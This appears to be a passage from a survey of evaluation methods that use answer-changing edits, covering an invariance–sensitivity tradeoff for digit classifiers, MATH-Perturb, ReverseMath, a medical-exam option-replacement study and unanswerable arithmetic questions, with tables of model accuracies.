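Training a network to be stable can make this worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, it was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original class even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then looked for changes within that limit that would turn one digit into another. They used the closest image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, to guide the changes. A change counted as successful if at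 least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label.

Changes found automatically altered which digit people saw in 37% of the images, and changes made by hand did so in 88%. On these altered images, the guaranteed classifier agreed with people 60% of the time for the automatic changes and only 12% for the manual ones. The guarantee held, but it covered changes that made the original class wrong.

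No single limit on the size of a change avoids both kinds of error. Suppose the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, while a harmless change in lighting has size 0.5. A classifier trained to ignore changes up to 0.2 may still fail when the lighting changes, but one trained to ignore changes up to 0.5 will label the new 5 as a 3. Avoiding both errors would require a measure of size under which every harmless change is smaller than every change that alters the digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification task. In their experiments, the more stable a model was, the more often its labels for the altered digits differed from people's.

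### Mathematics problems with new answers

Mathematics problems are a convenient test for language models because a small edit can change the answer and a person can check the new one. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctoral students rewrite 279 difficult competition problems in two ways, each of which changed the answer. The original method still worked on the simple version, while the hard version looked similar to the original problem but needed a different method. The table gives accuracies for five of the 18 models.

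| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B shows the clearest sign of memorization. It solved 32.3% of the original problems that came from the collection's training set but only 5.2% of those from its test set. After the simple edits, which changed the answers, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems.

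The simple edits made little difference to the stronger models, so these models were not just reciting answers. The drop on the hard versions is less easy to interpret because those problems are also harder. Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of wrong solutions. They estimated that misapplied memorized methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 20 errors.

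In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The original task is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them put the three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then have the middle seat, which is true of two of the six possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of its 20 attempts. In 30% of its wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

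More recent work suggests that models seldom repeat an old answer outright. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swapped a problem's answer with one of its given numbers. For example, "6 boxes hold 4 pens each; how many pens are there?" becomes "24 pens fill 6 boxes equally; how many are in each box?" Across 20 open-weight models, responses to the rewritten problems matched the original answer 1.4% of the time for school arithmetic and 0.2% of the time for a 2026 problem set that combines mathematics with common sense.

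Models gave the original answer 5.7% of the time on a cruder version of the reversed problems, but that version left the original question in the text next to the new one, so some models may have answered the original question. Zhao and colleagues say the lower rates on newer problems are consistent with memorization, since those problems are less likely to have been in the training data. The sets also differ in difficulty and in the range of possible answers, which affects how often a wrong answer matches the original by chance.

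Some individual failures are hard to explain any other way. In one reversed problem, a model calculated the correct answer, −1, but then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative. It followed this with a false subtraction that gave 20, the answer to the original problem.

Reversing the problems lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on one set of competition problems, while Gemma3-27B's rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on the following year's set. Reversing a problem can change its difficulty, sometimes making it easier, so a fall in accuracy after a label-changing edit does not prove that the model missed the change. Counting how often the model repeats the old answer tests this more directly.

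### Replacing the correct option

In a related test, described in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions remained in the test. Without that check, about a third of the questions could have had a wrong or doubtful answer key.

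| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The two models trained to reason step by step lost the least. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 8.8 points, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19.

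Bedi and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning about the patient. That is possible, but the new option also makes the task harder. A model that previously only had to recognize "reassurance" as the right treatment must now reject every other option. Models may also have learned that "none of the others" is rarely correct in exams.

Studies outside medicine support this second explanation. *None of the Others* (2025) made the same replacement in general exams and found that accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model. Some models did worse than random guessing, which a lack of knowledge alone would not cause. The study suggests they had learned to avoid the option. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5%. A useful control is to also replace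 a wrong option with "none of the others" and count how often the model chooses it.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would score.

### Questions with no correct answer

Some edits make a question unanswerable, and the right response is then to say so. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* combined such edits with six kinds of answer-preserving change. It tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 4,473 questions made from 100 school arithmetic problems. When a question was unanswerable, another language model judged whether the response pointed this out.

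The models reliably flagged questions that lacked essential information or cited invented evidence. But when a question had an impossible premise, such as someone taking eight apples from a basket of five, all four tended to calculate a number anyway. The stronger models handled changes to wording and format well, so a test that used only such changes would have missed this weakness.

People may disagree about whether other edits should change the answer. Suppose a problem gives the price of a ticket as $12, and someone adds the note "I think it was $15 last time". One reader may treat the note as irrelevant, while another takes it as a correction. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) studies whether language models can predict when such additions will flip an answer. It looks for additions on which different models disagree, and its instructions warn against changes that confuse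 every model because they are unclear or contradictory.

Disputed edits like this do not fit any of the four outcomes. An analyst can find them by having at least two people answer each edited question before any model does. If the people agree, their answer becomes the answer key. If they disagree, the analyst should rewrite or drop the edit, because neither a flip nor an unchanged answer would show that the model was wrong.
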